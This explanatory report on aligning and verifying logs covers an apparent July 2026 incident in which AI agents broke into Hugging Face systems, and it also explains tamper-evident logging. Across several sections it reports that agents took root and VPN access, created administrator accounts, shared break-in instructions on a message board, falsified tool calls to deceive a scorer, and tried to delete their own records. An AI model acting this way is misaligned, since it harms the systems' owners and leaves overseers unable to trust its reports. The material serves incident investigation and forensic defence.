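| Access to source code, 12 July | 23:08 | 22:59 | −9 min |

Different people wrote these summaries, so the entries in a row may not describe the same event. Hugging Face recorded more than five actions a minute on 11 July, so two vaguely similar entries can easily fall within ten minutes of each other even if they describe different events. The two small differences are therefore weak evidence that the clocks agreed. The large differences need an explanation, and the usual clock faults are easy to test for.

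If Hugging Face's clock had been behind OpenAI's by a constant amount, every row would show roughly the same difference, but the differences range from −9 minutes to more than seven hours. Even if the two close matches are coincidences and we use only the sandbox and cluster rows, no constant offset fits both, because one requires at least 4 hours 29 minutes and the other about 1 hour 17 minutes.

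Steady drift does not explain the differences either. The offset would have to shrink by 192 minutes in the 66 hours and 42 minutes between the two events on Hugging Face's clock. That is 69 minutes a day, or about 48,000 parts per million, which is thousands of times the drift of an ordinary computer clock, and somebody would have noticed it. Several large jumps could produce any set of differences, but neither company has reported one.

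A time-zone error should produce a difference close to a whole, half or quarter hour. In July, New York is four hours behind UTC and California seven. Reading Californian time as UTC would leave 33 minutes of the 7 hours and 33 minutes unexplained, and reading New York time as UTC would leave 29 minutes of the 4 hours and 29 minutes. The cluster times are 77 minutes apart, but "around midnight" is too vague for an exact test. These differences exclude a single time-zone mistake as the explanation for all of them, but a single entry could still be wrong because a mistake could have affected one log and not the others.

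OpenAI gives the midnight time without a time zone, in its narrative rather than its UTC table. It is very unlikely to be midnight in California, which was 07:00 UTC on 12 July, because the agents seem to have had high-level access in several clusters before then. OpenAI writes that they got that access less than 13 hours after first running code on one server. They ran the first command at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, so they must have had the access before 05:07 UTC on 12 July.

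### What "first" means in each timeline

Clock errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences. The companies may have applied different standards. For the sandbox, OpenAI describes the access at 11:34 as confirmed but limited, because the agent had to submit each command separately. Two agents obtained an interactive connection with root access only at 20:16. "Root access" could reasonably mean either stage. If Hugging Face counted the first command that ran with root rights and OpenAI waited for firmer proof, the two companies could date it hours apart even if their clocks agreed.

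This cannot explain the 08:30 entry, however. Running a root command is itself code execution, so the first code execution on a machine cannot come after the first root command. If both companies mean the same sandbox and Hugging Face's time is right, code first ran there before 08:30. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that OpenAI did not have, or had not recognised, the evidence of the earlier command. Neither report explains the difference, so this is an inference.

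OpenAI's table gives some support to the earlier time. At 03:32 UTC an agent used the message board to post a key and complete instructions for breaking into the sandbox. Another agent could have followed them by 04:01, 29 minutes later. The post also makes a first break-in at 08:30 less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because the instructions could have failed or gone unused for hours.

When two log holders give different times for the first occurrence of something, each time is only an upper limit, since an earlier occurrence may be missing from that party's records. If the clocks are sound and both parties mean the same kind of event, investigators should record in the combined timeline that it first happened at or before the earlier time, not average the two. Here the entry would be "root access on the sandbox by 04:01".

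"Root" can also refer to different machines. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents obtained root access to the virtual machines running their own test sandboxes. Those machines belonged to OpenAI, not to the organisation that used Modal. An investigator who searched both reports for "root" and "9 July" could match one of these break-ins with Hugging Face's 04:01 event and calculate a clock offset from two unrelated events.

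The two timelines may date cluster-wide access differently for at least three reasons. Hugging Face may have recorded when an agent gained the necessary rights, and OpenAI when an agent used them to list the connected clusters. Different agents may have reached the same goal at different times, which is plausible with hundreds of them at work. Or the two entries may refer to different clusters, since the agents got into more than one. The published timelines don't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

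Accounts can also give different dates simply because events ran past midnight. In Intelliway's account, the agents reached Hugging Face's source code at 23:08 on 12 July and opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code. OpenAI dates a draft pull request to 13 July. If the agents took another hour to prepare it, both accounts are right.

### The two VPN enrolments

Hugging Face protected parts of its network with a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only enrolled machines. Hugging Face's timeline has an enrolment at 21:23, and OpenAI's has one at 22:59, 96 minutes later. This resembles the 77-minute difference for cluster access, and an investigator might conclude that OpenAI's times for these steps were about an hour and a half late.

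But the enrolment in Hugging Face's timeline was on 11 July and the one in OpenAI's was on 12 July, a difference of 25 hours and 36 minutes. Treating them as one event would require a clock or date error of more than a day, and the entries for the stored secrets and the source code would then no longer match closely. These are probably two separate enrolments.

Hugging Face's timeline contains many more entries. According to Intelliway, the agents enrolled sandboxes between 01:03 and 04:38 on 12 July, and they enrolled 181 in total. If all 181 enrolments fell within that period, they were 71 seconds apart on average. An investigator who matched records by time alone would therefore find a match within about a minute for almost any enrolment that another party recorded in those hours, even if the two records described different enrolments. Matching by the machine's identifier, or by the key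 it received on enrolment, would be much safer.

Wijk and colleagues reproduce two messages from the message board that seem to refer to the Modal-hosted sandbox joining the VPN. The messages contain the numbers 2231 and 2235, apparently times of day, but no date. If the numbers are correct UTC times and the messages date from 11 or 12 July, the sandbox had joined before 22:59 on 12 July. OpenAI's entry would then be for a later enrolment, perhaps the one that the agents used to reach the source code. Anyone with the full copy of the board could check this, because its entries have timestamps.

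Individual file uploads to Hugging Face would work better as shared events than any of these milestones, because both the agent's transcript and the platform log should contain them. If HiddenLayer catalogued the same file and timed it with its own clock, that would provide a third timestamp for a closure check. None of the published reports makes this comparison.

### A seven-hour gap at the start of the message board

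OpenAI and METR agree closely on the times of several events. OpenAI records the discovery of exposed Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 09:40. OpenAI places the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and the first command on one of those servers at 16:07, while Wijk and colleagues give around 04:40 and around 16:00. The two accounts differ on how many credentials were discovered. OpenAI counts 14 valid ones, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

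The start of the message board is an exception. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, but METR has the board starting at 23:00. California, where OpenAI is based, is seven hours behind UTC in July. If somebody labelled a Californian time as UTC, the first entry would actually date from 23:01 UTC, one minute after METR's time.

METR's own account offers a better explanation. Agents wrote messages by creating folders in the package store and using the folder names as text. The agent that started the board first noticed that it could create folders and made several as a test. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it created one whose name asked other agents for help. Seven hours before 23:00 is 16:00, so OpenAI probably dated the first successful folder, and METR the first folder whose name was a message.

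This is still an inference, because OpenAI describes its entry as a message between agents. But the time-zone explanation requires an error in one row of a table whose other times match METR's, and it would make the seven hours in the agent's own history a coincidence. The agent's transcript and the server log for that folder could settle the question.

An even earlier board existed elsewhere in the package store, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents were using it about five hours before the main one. Accurate clocks could therefore give at least three different times for when the agents began to communicate on 8 July.

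### How METR dated individual actions

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these in the time available. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated them from the contents of the transcripts:

1. They took the actions of one agent in the order in which the transcript lists them.
2. They looked for moments when the agent saw the real time, for instance because it appeared in the output of a command, and used these as fixed points.
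3. They spread the actions between two neighbouring fixed points evenly over the time between them.

Suppose that the agent saw the time t1 at action number n1 and the time t2 at action number n2. The estimated time of an action with the number n between them is

t = t1 + (t2 − t1) × (n − n1) / (n2 − n1).

If the agent saw 14:00 at action 200 and 14:10 at action 260, the formula puts action 230 at 14:05. The calculation is the same as for a straight-line clock model, but uses the position in the transcript instead of a clock reading.

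An action's position in a transcript indicates time much less accurately than a quartz clock does, because actions take very different amounts of time. Suppose that action 210 was a program that ran for eight minutes and the other actions took about two seconds each. Action 230 then happened at about 14:09, so the estimate of 14:05 is four minutes too early. The action must still have happened between 14:00 and 14:10 if the two fixed points are right and the transcript is in the right order.

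The fixed points can be wrong too. An agent may see the date of an old file, or a time without a time zone, and a program searching for fixed points could mistake either for the current time. The agent's own machine may also have had the wrong time. One board message contains both "OS1704" and "SCAFF2010". These could be readings from the operating system and from the software that ran the agent, in which case the two clocks were more than three hours apart. Wijk and colleagues do not explain the labels, so this is speculation. In another message, "OS2113" matches the 21:13 UTC that they give for it.

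To test the method, the team hid each known time in turn, estimated it from the remaining fixed points and compared the estimate with the hidden time. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds. Ninety per cent of the errors were within about a minute, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The other 0.2 per cent, almost 280 cases, had larger errors, the largest being about nine hours.

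These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy for a typical action. The team could only hide times that it knew, and most of those come from stretches in which an agent saw the time often. For example, an agent might see the time once a minute for an hour and then work for eight hours without seeing it. The first hour would provide about 60 test cases, each with another known time a minute away on either side, so the errors would be small. The next eight hours might contain hundreds of actions but would provide no test cases. If the agent spent six of those hours waiting for a program to finish, many of the estimated times could be hours off.

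Wijk and colleagues also checked their estimates against the exact times of 20 tool calls, which OpenAI retrieved and which did not depend on what the agents saw. They describe the method as reasonably well validated. But with only 20 cases, even if they were a random sample and every estimate was close, the estimates for up to about 14 per cent of all actions could still have large errors, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

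This accuracy is good enough for METR's hourly charts of the agents' activity, because an error of 12 seconds, or even five minutes, hardly changes the number of messages in an hour. Putting two individual actions in order is more demanding, because the ordering rule requires the largest possible error for each action, not the median. The time between an action and the fixed points on either side would provide that limit, so a timeline of this kind should ideally give this interval for every action.

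### Which agent was first

In at least one case, Wijk and colleagues cannot tell which of two agents posted an idea first. Within an hour of the main board's start, an agent called c03220 posted that it was probably possible to calculate the answer to any task from public information. Another agent posted the same idea on the earlier board, but the researchers do not know when, and it may have been after the main board had started. One agent may have copied the idea from the other, or both may have found it independently.

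The order of events is clearer for the agents' mailboxes. On 9 July at 21:13 UTC, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. Roughly five hours later, a second agent created a similar folder. In its reasoning, the second agent treated the idea as new, so Wijk and colleagues believe it invented the mailbox independently. The five-hour gap is enough to show which agent was first, unless one of the recorded times has an exceptionally large error.

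In a later case, the order of events does not depend on the estimated times. About seven minutes after one agent created an inbox, another inspected it, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and set up its own inbox. The second agent could not have inspected the first inbox before it existed, so by Lamport's rules the first inbox was created before the second, even if the estimated times were wrong by an hour.

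## What alignment can and cannot reveal when records are altered or missing

VLBI assumes that no station has falsified its data, but incident investigators cannot assume this about the logs they receive. A person or an AI agent who deliberately alters a log can choose a change that will pass the investigators' checks, whereas clock drift occurs independently of those checks.

Three parties could tamper with the records. An intruder may gain control of the server that stores the log, though usually not of servers at the other organisations involved. The AI agent may falsify the record of its own run. The log holder can change or delete anything in its files before handing them over, and may have weeks to do so. These roles can overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were intruders in Hugging Face's systems and also the subject of OpenAI's transcripts.

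### What comparison can expose

Another log can contradict an altered entry only if it contains the same event, or one that must have come before or after it. How much a comparison reveals therefore depends on what the alterer changed:

| Alteration | Other logs expose it if | It goes unnoticed if |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting a whole log | A separate record links that clock to UTC | Investigators have only the offset between logs, where the shift looks like a clock error |
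| Shifting one block of entries | A shared event moved with the block | The block contains only private events and stays between the same shared events |
| Reordering entries | Messages between the parties fix their order | Nothing outside the log depends on their order |
| Inventing an entry | It describes contact with a party whose log has no match | It describes a private event |
| Deleting an entry | The other party still has its half of a shared event | The event was private and left no other trace |
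| Withholding records | Other logs refer to them | Nothing that investigators have refers to them |

Shifting all the timestamps in a log is hard to notice but often does little harm, because the clock model removes the shift along with any real clock error. Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) list tampering alongside natural drift and malfunction as causes of a wrong system clock, and the timestamps alone do not show which one occurred. The shift matters mainly if investigators have no other log or rely on the altered one for UTC. They can sometimes detect it by comparing the altered log with another from the same machine that the alterer forgot to change.

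### Moving a block and moving a single event

Suppose the host's clock is 2.3 seconds ahead of the lab's, network delay is negligible, and the lab sent the host three requests. Between the second and third requests, somebody deleted a file on the host, and only the host recorded the deletion. The host later adds five minutes to the timestamp of everything it logged between 14:05 and 14:25.

| Event | Lab's log | Host's log, original | Host's log, altered |
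|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 14:00:00.0 | 14:00:02.3 | 14:00:02.3 |
| Second request | 14:10:00.0 | 14:10:02.3 | 14:15:02.3 |
| File deletion | No entry | 14:20:02.3 | 14:25:02.3 |
| Third request | 14:30:00.0 | 14:30:02.3 | 14:30:02.3 |

The offset jumps from 2.3 to 302.3 seconds at the second request and returns to 2.3 by the third. A clock that jumped five minutes ahead and later back would produce the same pattern, so the offsets prove that some times are wrong but not that anyone falsified them.

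The host could have avoided the jump by changing only the time of the file deletion, not that of the second request. The offset would then be 2.3 seconds at all three requests, and comparison with the lab's log would not expose the false time. The host can put the deletion anywhere between the second and third requests, up to ten minutes earlier or later than it happened. In general, if the nearest shared events are at times s1 and s2, a party can move a private event that happened at time t back by up to t − s1 or forward by up to s2 − t. Errors in the clock model add a little to both limits. A shared event every minute would limit the falsification to about a minute, whereas a six-hour gap would allow almost six hours.

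This limit holds only if something fixes the event's place in the sequence. If the host numbers its entries consecutively, changing the deletion's timestamp to after the third request puts the timestamps out of order. Cryptographic protection can prevent the host from renumbering the entries. If the host can renumber them, only their content can reveal the change, for instance if the third request asks the host to restore the deleted file. Without such a link, the host could move the deletion to the next day.

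Frequent shared events also help only if different parties hold the two logs. According to OpenAI, a program that its agents ran on Hugging Face's servers fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. If both the server and the platform logged these requests, an intruder who controlled only the server could move an entry in the server's log by only a few seconds before it contradicted the platform's log. But Hugging Face would have held both logs and could in principle have changed them together.

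### When two logs disagree

The jump at the second request does not show whose log is wrong. The host may have moved its entry five minutes later, or the lab may have moved its own five minutes earlier. A request that appears in only one log is also ambiguous. The sender may have invented it or the receiver may have deleted it, but there may also have been no tampering, if the network lost the request or the receiver does not log requests of that type.

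A third log can help identify which log is wrong. Suppose a package service exchanged requests with both the lab and the host around 14:10. If its offset from the lab stays constant while its offset from the host jumps by five minutes, the simplest explanation is that the host's times are wrong.

If the lab and the service both moved their entries five minutes earlier, the closure check would still give zero, and investigators who trusted the majority would wrongly reject the host's accurate log. This could happen without collusion. The lab and the service might take their time from the same server, which ran five minutes slow for a while, or an intruder might break into a storage service they both use and alter both logs. Investigators should therefore count independent sources, which may be fewer than the logs.

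They can also give some logs more weight than others. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) proposes a system for scoring how well different data sources resist tampering. For example, a copy that an outsider took on the day of the incident deserves more weight than a file that a company facing a lawsuit had six weeks to edit.

A dispute over doping records shows how much such an early copy can matter. According to an award by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) obtained a copy of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's database from a whistleblower in October 2017. In January 2019 it took forensic copies at the laboratory. With two versions of the database, investigators can compare records even of events that only the laboratory recorded. WADA (2021) concluded that the Russian authorities had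 deleted and manipulated data, and had planted fabricated messages to frame Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) lists among the deletions 25 messages that implicated another former staff member in swapping samples.

Comparing the two versions could not by itself show which was authentic, since a message that appears only in the older copy might have been deleted from the database later or forged in the copy. RUSADA (2021), the Russian anti-doping agency, disputed the findings as one-sided and unproven, and said it had never had access to the data. After a forensic investigation, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) nevertheless found RUSADA non-compliant in December 2020 because WADA had not received authentic data (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2020).

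### How many parties a majority needs

Computer scientists have worked out how many members a group needs to agree on the time when some of them are faulty or dishonest. Lamport and Melliar-Smith (1985), in *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults*, deal with the hardest case, a "two-faced" clock that shows different times to different parties. In their example, one clock reads 1:00 and another 2:00, while a third, faulty clock shows 0:00 to the first party and 3:00 to the second. Each honest party sees one clock an hour behind its own and one an hour ahead, so neither has a reason to adjust and they stay an hour apart.

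With a fourth party, the honest ones can agree. A group needs 3f + 1 members to cope with f faulty ones, and Lamport and Melliar-Smith cite a proof that fewer are not enough unless the members use digital signatures. Their first algorithm shows where the number comes from. Let δ be the largest difference between two honest clocks, and ignore the small errors in reading them. Each party reads all n clocks, replaces any reading that differs from its own by more than δ with its own, and averages the results.

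Two honest parties use the same reading for every honest clock. For a faulty clock, each uses a reading within δ of its own clock, and their own clocks are within δ of each other, so the two readings differ by at most 3δ. With f faulty clocks, the two averages differ by at most

3fδ / n.

This is smaller than δ only if n is greater than 3f. With one faulty clock, each round shrinks the largest possible difference by a quarter if there are four parties, but may not shrink it at all if there are three. If the parties sign their messages, so that nobody can change a message unnoticed while passing it on, another algorithm works with 2f + 1 parties.

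These results are about clocks that must agree while running, when no party can be sure what the others have seen. Investigators working after an incident have an easier task, because once each log holder has handed over one fixed copy, everyone sees the same timestamps. Lamport and Melliar-Smith note that a median gives a good value as long as only a minority of the values are bad, so if each log has a single offset, three logs are enough to cope with one bad one. The original problem returns if a log holder gives a regulator one version and a court another, but the regulator and the court can compare their copies.

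A log holder can still imitate a two-faced clock within a single log by shifting the entries it shares with different parties by different amounts. Suppose party C moves the entries it shares with A an hour later and those it shares with B an hour earlier. The sum of the clock offsets around the triangle of A, B and C is then wrong by two hours, which reveals a problem but not who caused it. If there is a fourth party, D, and C shifted its entries by a different amount for each of the other three, only the offsets around the triangle of A, B and D sum to zero, which points to C. If C altered only the entries it shares with A, the triangles still show that the comparison between A and C is wrong, but not which of the two altered its entries.

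The formulas also assume that every party records the same events. Usually only two parties record a request, and by definition only one records a private event, so investigators with ten logs may still be unable to settle the most important entry by majority.

### Deletions and withheld records

Investigators can detect a deletion only from the traces it leaves. *Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) illustrates this with an electronic door lock that keeps both a log file and a database. Switching the lock to administrator mode leaves a trace in each. If someone removes only the log entry, the deletion is incomplete because the database still contains the other trace. If they have to use administrator mode to delete an entry, they may leave new traces, which make the deletion visible. Investigators can recognise either kind, but they cannot identify a deletion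 that removes every trace of an action and leaves none of its own.

Neale and colleagues think such a perfect deletion would be very difficult on Windows or macOS, which record so much in so many places, but possibly easier on simple devices. Logs at other organisations make it harder still. If the cloud host records connections, an agent that removes every trace of a login from the victim's server would also have to break into the host to remove the connection from its log. Other organisations' logs do not protect records of private events in this way.

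Investigators can notice an incomplete deletion only if they know which entries an action normally leaves. Unlocking, opening, closing and relocking the door should leave four entries, so finding only three is suspicious. For an AI agent, they could check whether each request to a service has the usual login before it and a response after it. They may have to build the tools themselves, because an earlier review by Neale found 27 published techniques for recognising tampering, none with a public implementation.

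According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, somebody in the Moscow case used a command that made previously deleted data unrecoverable. WADA's investigators discovered the command, so the deletion was visible in Neale and colleagues' sense, even though the command had destroyed the contents.

Withheld records leave the same gaps as deleted ones, but the log holder may still have them. Investigators can use a request number from another party's log to ask for a specific record. If a company withholds the log of a machine that nobody outside the company ever contacted, comparing logs won't reveal that it exists.

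### Falsified tool calls in the July transcripts

The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence that AI agents falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they had, in which the agent had falsified some tool calls, so those entries do not correctly show what the agent ran or what came back. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts, rather than human investigators, but the false entries mislead human readers too.

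All the falsifications the team found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7 per cent, because the automated search missed several cases the researchers knew about. They looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but concede that a sufficiently good one might be undetectable from the transcript. They argue that one that good would be a large step from these tests, so they would have expected to see cases in between. This is reasonable, since the agents shared their progress on a message board the team could read, but the team did not search the board thoroughly for reports of such a success.

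Outside logs can expose some of these falsifications. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless command when the agent was sending a request to Hugging Face, Hugging Face's log should contain a request that the transcript lacks. A command that ran only inside the agent's sandbox leaves no outside record unless the sandbox's operator logged it separately. A false output could also contain a false time, which would be a problem for METR's dating method because it takes its fixed points from what the agents saw.

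Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period they investigated. Some agents edited log files they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts the team read, which a different mechanism had produced.

The copy of the message board is less certain because agents had opportunities to change the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. On 13 July, agents obtained administrator credentials for the package store that held the board. On 19 July, agents from another run regained access using material the earlier ones had left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

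Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way. The board was useful to the agents, so they had little reason to alter it. But the team had no transcripts of the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, when editing the board would have been relatively easy, so it could not rule out important changes.

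### Testing whether a record is complete

To test a record for gaps, investigators can pick entries at random from another record and look for their counterparts in the one being tested. The share they find is an estimate of how much of the activity the tested record contains.

Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI model search the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For another six it found the agent, or a script by that agent, but not the action, and for one it found neither. Some transcripts ended too early, in one case about three and a half hours before the message. Others had lost a stretch of activity when the agent's computing environment reset. One agent affected by a reset noticed messages it did not remember sending.

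The team concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of it. The sample alone does not quite support the first figure, because with one failure in 100, the usual 95 per cent interval allows up to about 5 per cent of the messages to have come from agents outside the set. For the second figure, the interval runs from about 86 to 97 per cent. A separate estimate that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity is consistent with that range.

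The same kind of test had shown that an earlier set of transcripts was far from complete. OpenAI had first provided about 285, which it said it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent. Allowing for missed matches raised the estimate to roughly 30 per cent.

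OpenAI then searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The team discovered the falsified tool calls only with this larger set. Searching for known steps of an attack can easily miss behaviour that nobody has thought to search for.

Tracing messages from the board to the transcripts can reveal missing transcripts, but it can't reveal messages deleted from the board, because the sample can't include them. To find deletions, investigators would have to start from the transcripts and look for each message on the board. Wijk and colleagues compiled about 110,000 messages from the transcripts for another purpose, compared with just over 70,000 messages and files on the board. The larger number includes duplicates and, the team believes, many messages that agents tried to post but could not, for example because they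 were too long, so the difference is not evidence of deletion. A test for deletion would have to separate those failed attempts from messages that reached the board.

Such a sample also omits agents that never posted and anything the agents communicated elsewhere, although OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95 per cent of their unauthorised communication through the package store. Rare messages are easy to miss too. If the transcripts behind 50 crucial messages were missing, a random sample of 100 from about 63,000 messages would have only an 8 per cent chance of including any of those 50.

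GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the tracing, was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it sometimes misled them. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction, but tracing would not reveal whether a log holder had removed an agent's transcript along with that agent's messages from the board. Starting from Hugging Face's log would be a stronger check, because OpenAI did not control it.

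If two logs lose entries at random, investigators can estimate how many shared events are missing from both. Suppose the lab's log contains 80 requests to the host, the host's log contains 70, and 60 appear in both. The host's log has 60 of the lab's 80, or 75 per cent, so investigators can estimate the total by dividing 70 by 0.75, which gives about 93. The two logs together contain 90 different requests, so by this estimate about three are missing from both. The method does not account for requests that somebody deliberately deleted from both logs. If somebody had removed the same 20 requests from each log before the investigators received them, the estimate would still be 93, but the true number would be about 113.

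## Making records hard to change or backdate

All these tests begin after an incident, when a log holder may already have had weeks to edit its files. A company that wants others to trust its log has to protect it beforehand. Cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a printer. A tamper-evident log only makes changes detectable, and most designs require someone the log holder doesn't control to keep a small piece of data from before the change.

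### Hash chains

That piece of data is usually a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an entry of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two entries with the same one. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

hash n = H(entry n, hash n−1).

Suppose the cloud host from the earlier example changes the time of the file deletion in its log. The hash of that entry changes, and so does every later hash. An investigator who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at the deletion. Removing, inserting or reordering entries also breaks the chain.

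The last entry has no successor, so a change to it breaks no link. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits at ten positions in a log, and the chain alone revealed all but the one in the last entry. More seriously, anyone can compute hashes, so a host that controls the whole file can change the deletion and recompute everything after it to produce a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, keeps such a chain, and its paper acknowledges that only a hash stored elsewhere would expose a complete rewrite.

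### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used a chain to date documents without having to trust the timestamping service. Clients send the service only the hash of a document. For request number n, the service signs a certificate

C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n)),

which contains the time t, the client's identity id, the document's hash y and a link L to the previous certificate:

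L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1))).

The service later gives the client the identity of the next client to make a request. Anyone who doubts the certificate can ask that next client for theirs, which must contain the same hash y(n), and can continue along the chain. The service cannot backdate a document, because other clients already hold the certificates that would have to include its hash. It cannot postdate one either, because the certificate would have to contain hashes that clients have not yet submitted.

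The service could still invent a chain of fake clients longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Publishing the chain's current hash prevents this. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used this method since 1995 and has printed its hash in the New York Times. To rewrite the chain unnoticed, Surety would also have to replace the old newspapers held in libraries.

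Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version without a central service, in which the document's hash selects other clients at random to sign its timestamp. If half of all clients were willing to cheat and the hash selected 40, a forger would have to try about a trillion versions of the document before all 40 were cheats.

### Keys that the machine erases

An intruder who takes over a server may want to remove the traces of the break-in from its log. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey describe a method that protects everything the server logged before the takeover. The server and a trusted machine elsewhere first agree on a secret key, A(0). For each entry j, the server then does the following:

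1. It adds the entry to a hash chain, which gives the hash Y(j).
2. It uses the current key A(j) to compute an authentication code for Y(j). Nobody can produce this code without the key.
3. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases A(j).

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds key 501. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot recover key 500 or any earlier key, so they cannproduce valid codes for altered versions of entries up to 500. The trusted machine still has A(0) and can use it to compute every key and check the whole log. If the intruder deletes entries, the trusted machine detects this at the next contact.

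But the intruder has the current key and can add any number of false entries with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a clever intruder might log a phony attack hours after the real one. The method also doesn't protect against a log holder that runs both machines, since that holder has the starting key.

Machines that belong to different organisations can protect each other's logs. In Schneier and Kelsey's "hash lattice", one machine sends its latest chain hash and the time to another, which records both in its own log and replies with its own latest hash. If the lab and the host did this every hour, anyone rewriting last week's entries in the lab's log would also have to rewrite the host's. Each exchange is also a shared event with a request and a reply, so investigators can use it to measure the clock offset if both logs record the times of sending and receipt.

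### Merkle trees

To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, a log holder may have to produce every later hash up to one that the investigator already has. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one for public logs of the certificates that vouch for a website's identity. Suppose the host's log has four entries: a request, a connection, the file deletion and a reply. The host first hashes each entry:

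a = H(0, request)

b = H(0, connection)

c = H(0, deletion)

d = H(0, reply).

It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left:

g = H(1, a, b)

h = H(1, c, d)

k = H(1, g, h).

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a combined hash as an entry. The last hash, k, is the root hash and depends on all four entries. The host gives the root hash to an outsider.

Later, the host wants to prove that the deletion was in the log without revealing the other entries. It gives the investigator the deletion entry and the inclusion proof, which consists of d and g. The investigator computes c from the entry, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h. If the result equals the k that the outsider kept, the log contained exactly this entry when the host computed k. If the host had since changed the time of the deletion, c would be different and the result would not match k.

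Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of 3 kilobytes.

A consistency proof shows that new entries were added to a log without changing the old ones. Suppose the host adds two entries, whose combined hash is i. The new root hash is H(1, k, i). An investigator who has the old root hash, k, needs only i to recompute the new one, and a match with the host's new root hash proves that the first four entries are unchanged. For other log sizes, the proof may need a few more hashes.

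Such a proof could have helped in July 2026, when agents had the chance to alter the message board before OpenAI copied it. If OpenAI had logged the board's contents in a Merkle tree and an outsider had kept the root hash from 12 July, Wijk and colleagues could have checked every message logged up to then against that hash.

When a certificate log accepts a certificate, it also returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and Laurie and colleagues explain that a log that cannot supply one has not worked correctly. If a cloud host gave a receipt for every request it logged, the sender would have evidence against the host if it later deleted the request.

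### Dating a record to within a minute

A timestamp authority is a service that confirms when a piece of data existed. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), often called RFC 3161, describes a protocol in which the authority receives only a hash of the data, adds the time and signs both. The authority can also include the accuracy of that time, which gives an earliest and a latest time for the signature. By default, investigators can order two such timestamps only by the rule that Heinzl and Nissl apply to logs.

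The signature proves that the data is no younger than the timestamp, but it may be years older. To set the other limit, the log holder can include something in the entry that nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number from a public service that publishes a new one every minute. Together, the two limits bracket the time when the log holder made the record:

1. At 14:03:00, the service publishes a random number.
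2. The host's software writes the entry "14:03:20, file deleted", adds the number and sends the hash of the whole entry to a timestamp authority.
3. The authority signs the hash with the time 14:04:00 and an accuracy of one second.

The host must have completed this record between 14:03:00 and 14:04:01. Investigators can check both limits without trusting the host's clock, but they have to trust the two services. If somebody leaked the random number an hour early, the host could have completed the record before 14:03:00, and a dishonest authority could sign a false time.

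The bracket also links the log to UTC, which comparing logs cannot do. If the host's clock really read 14:03:20 when the record was written, it was at most 20 seconds fast or 41 seconds slow. These bounds are far too wide to order an agent's actions, but they would reveal a log shifted by an hour.

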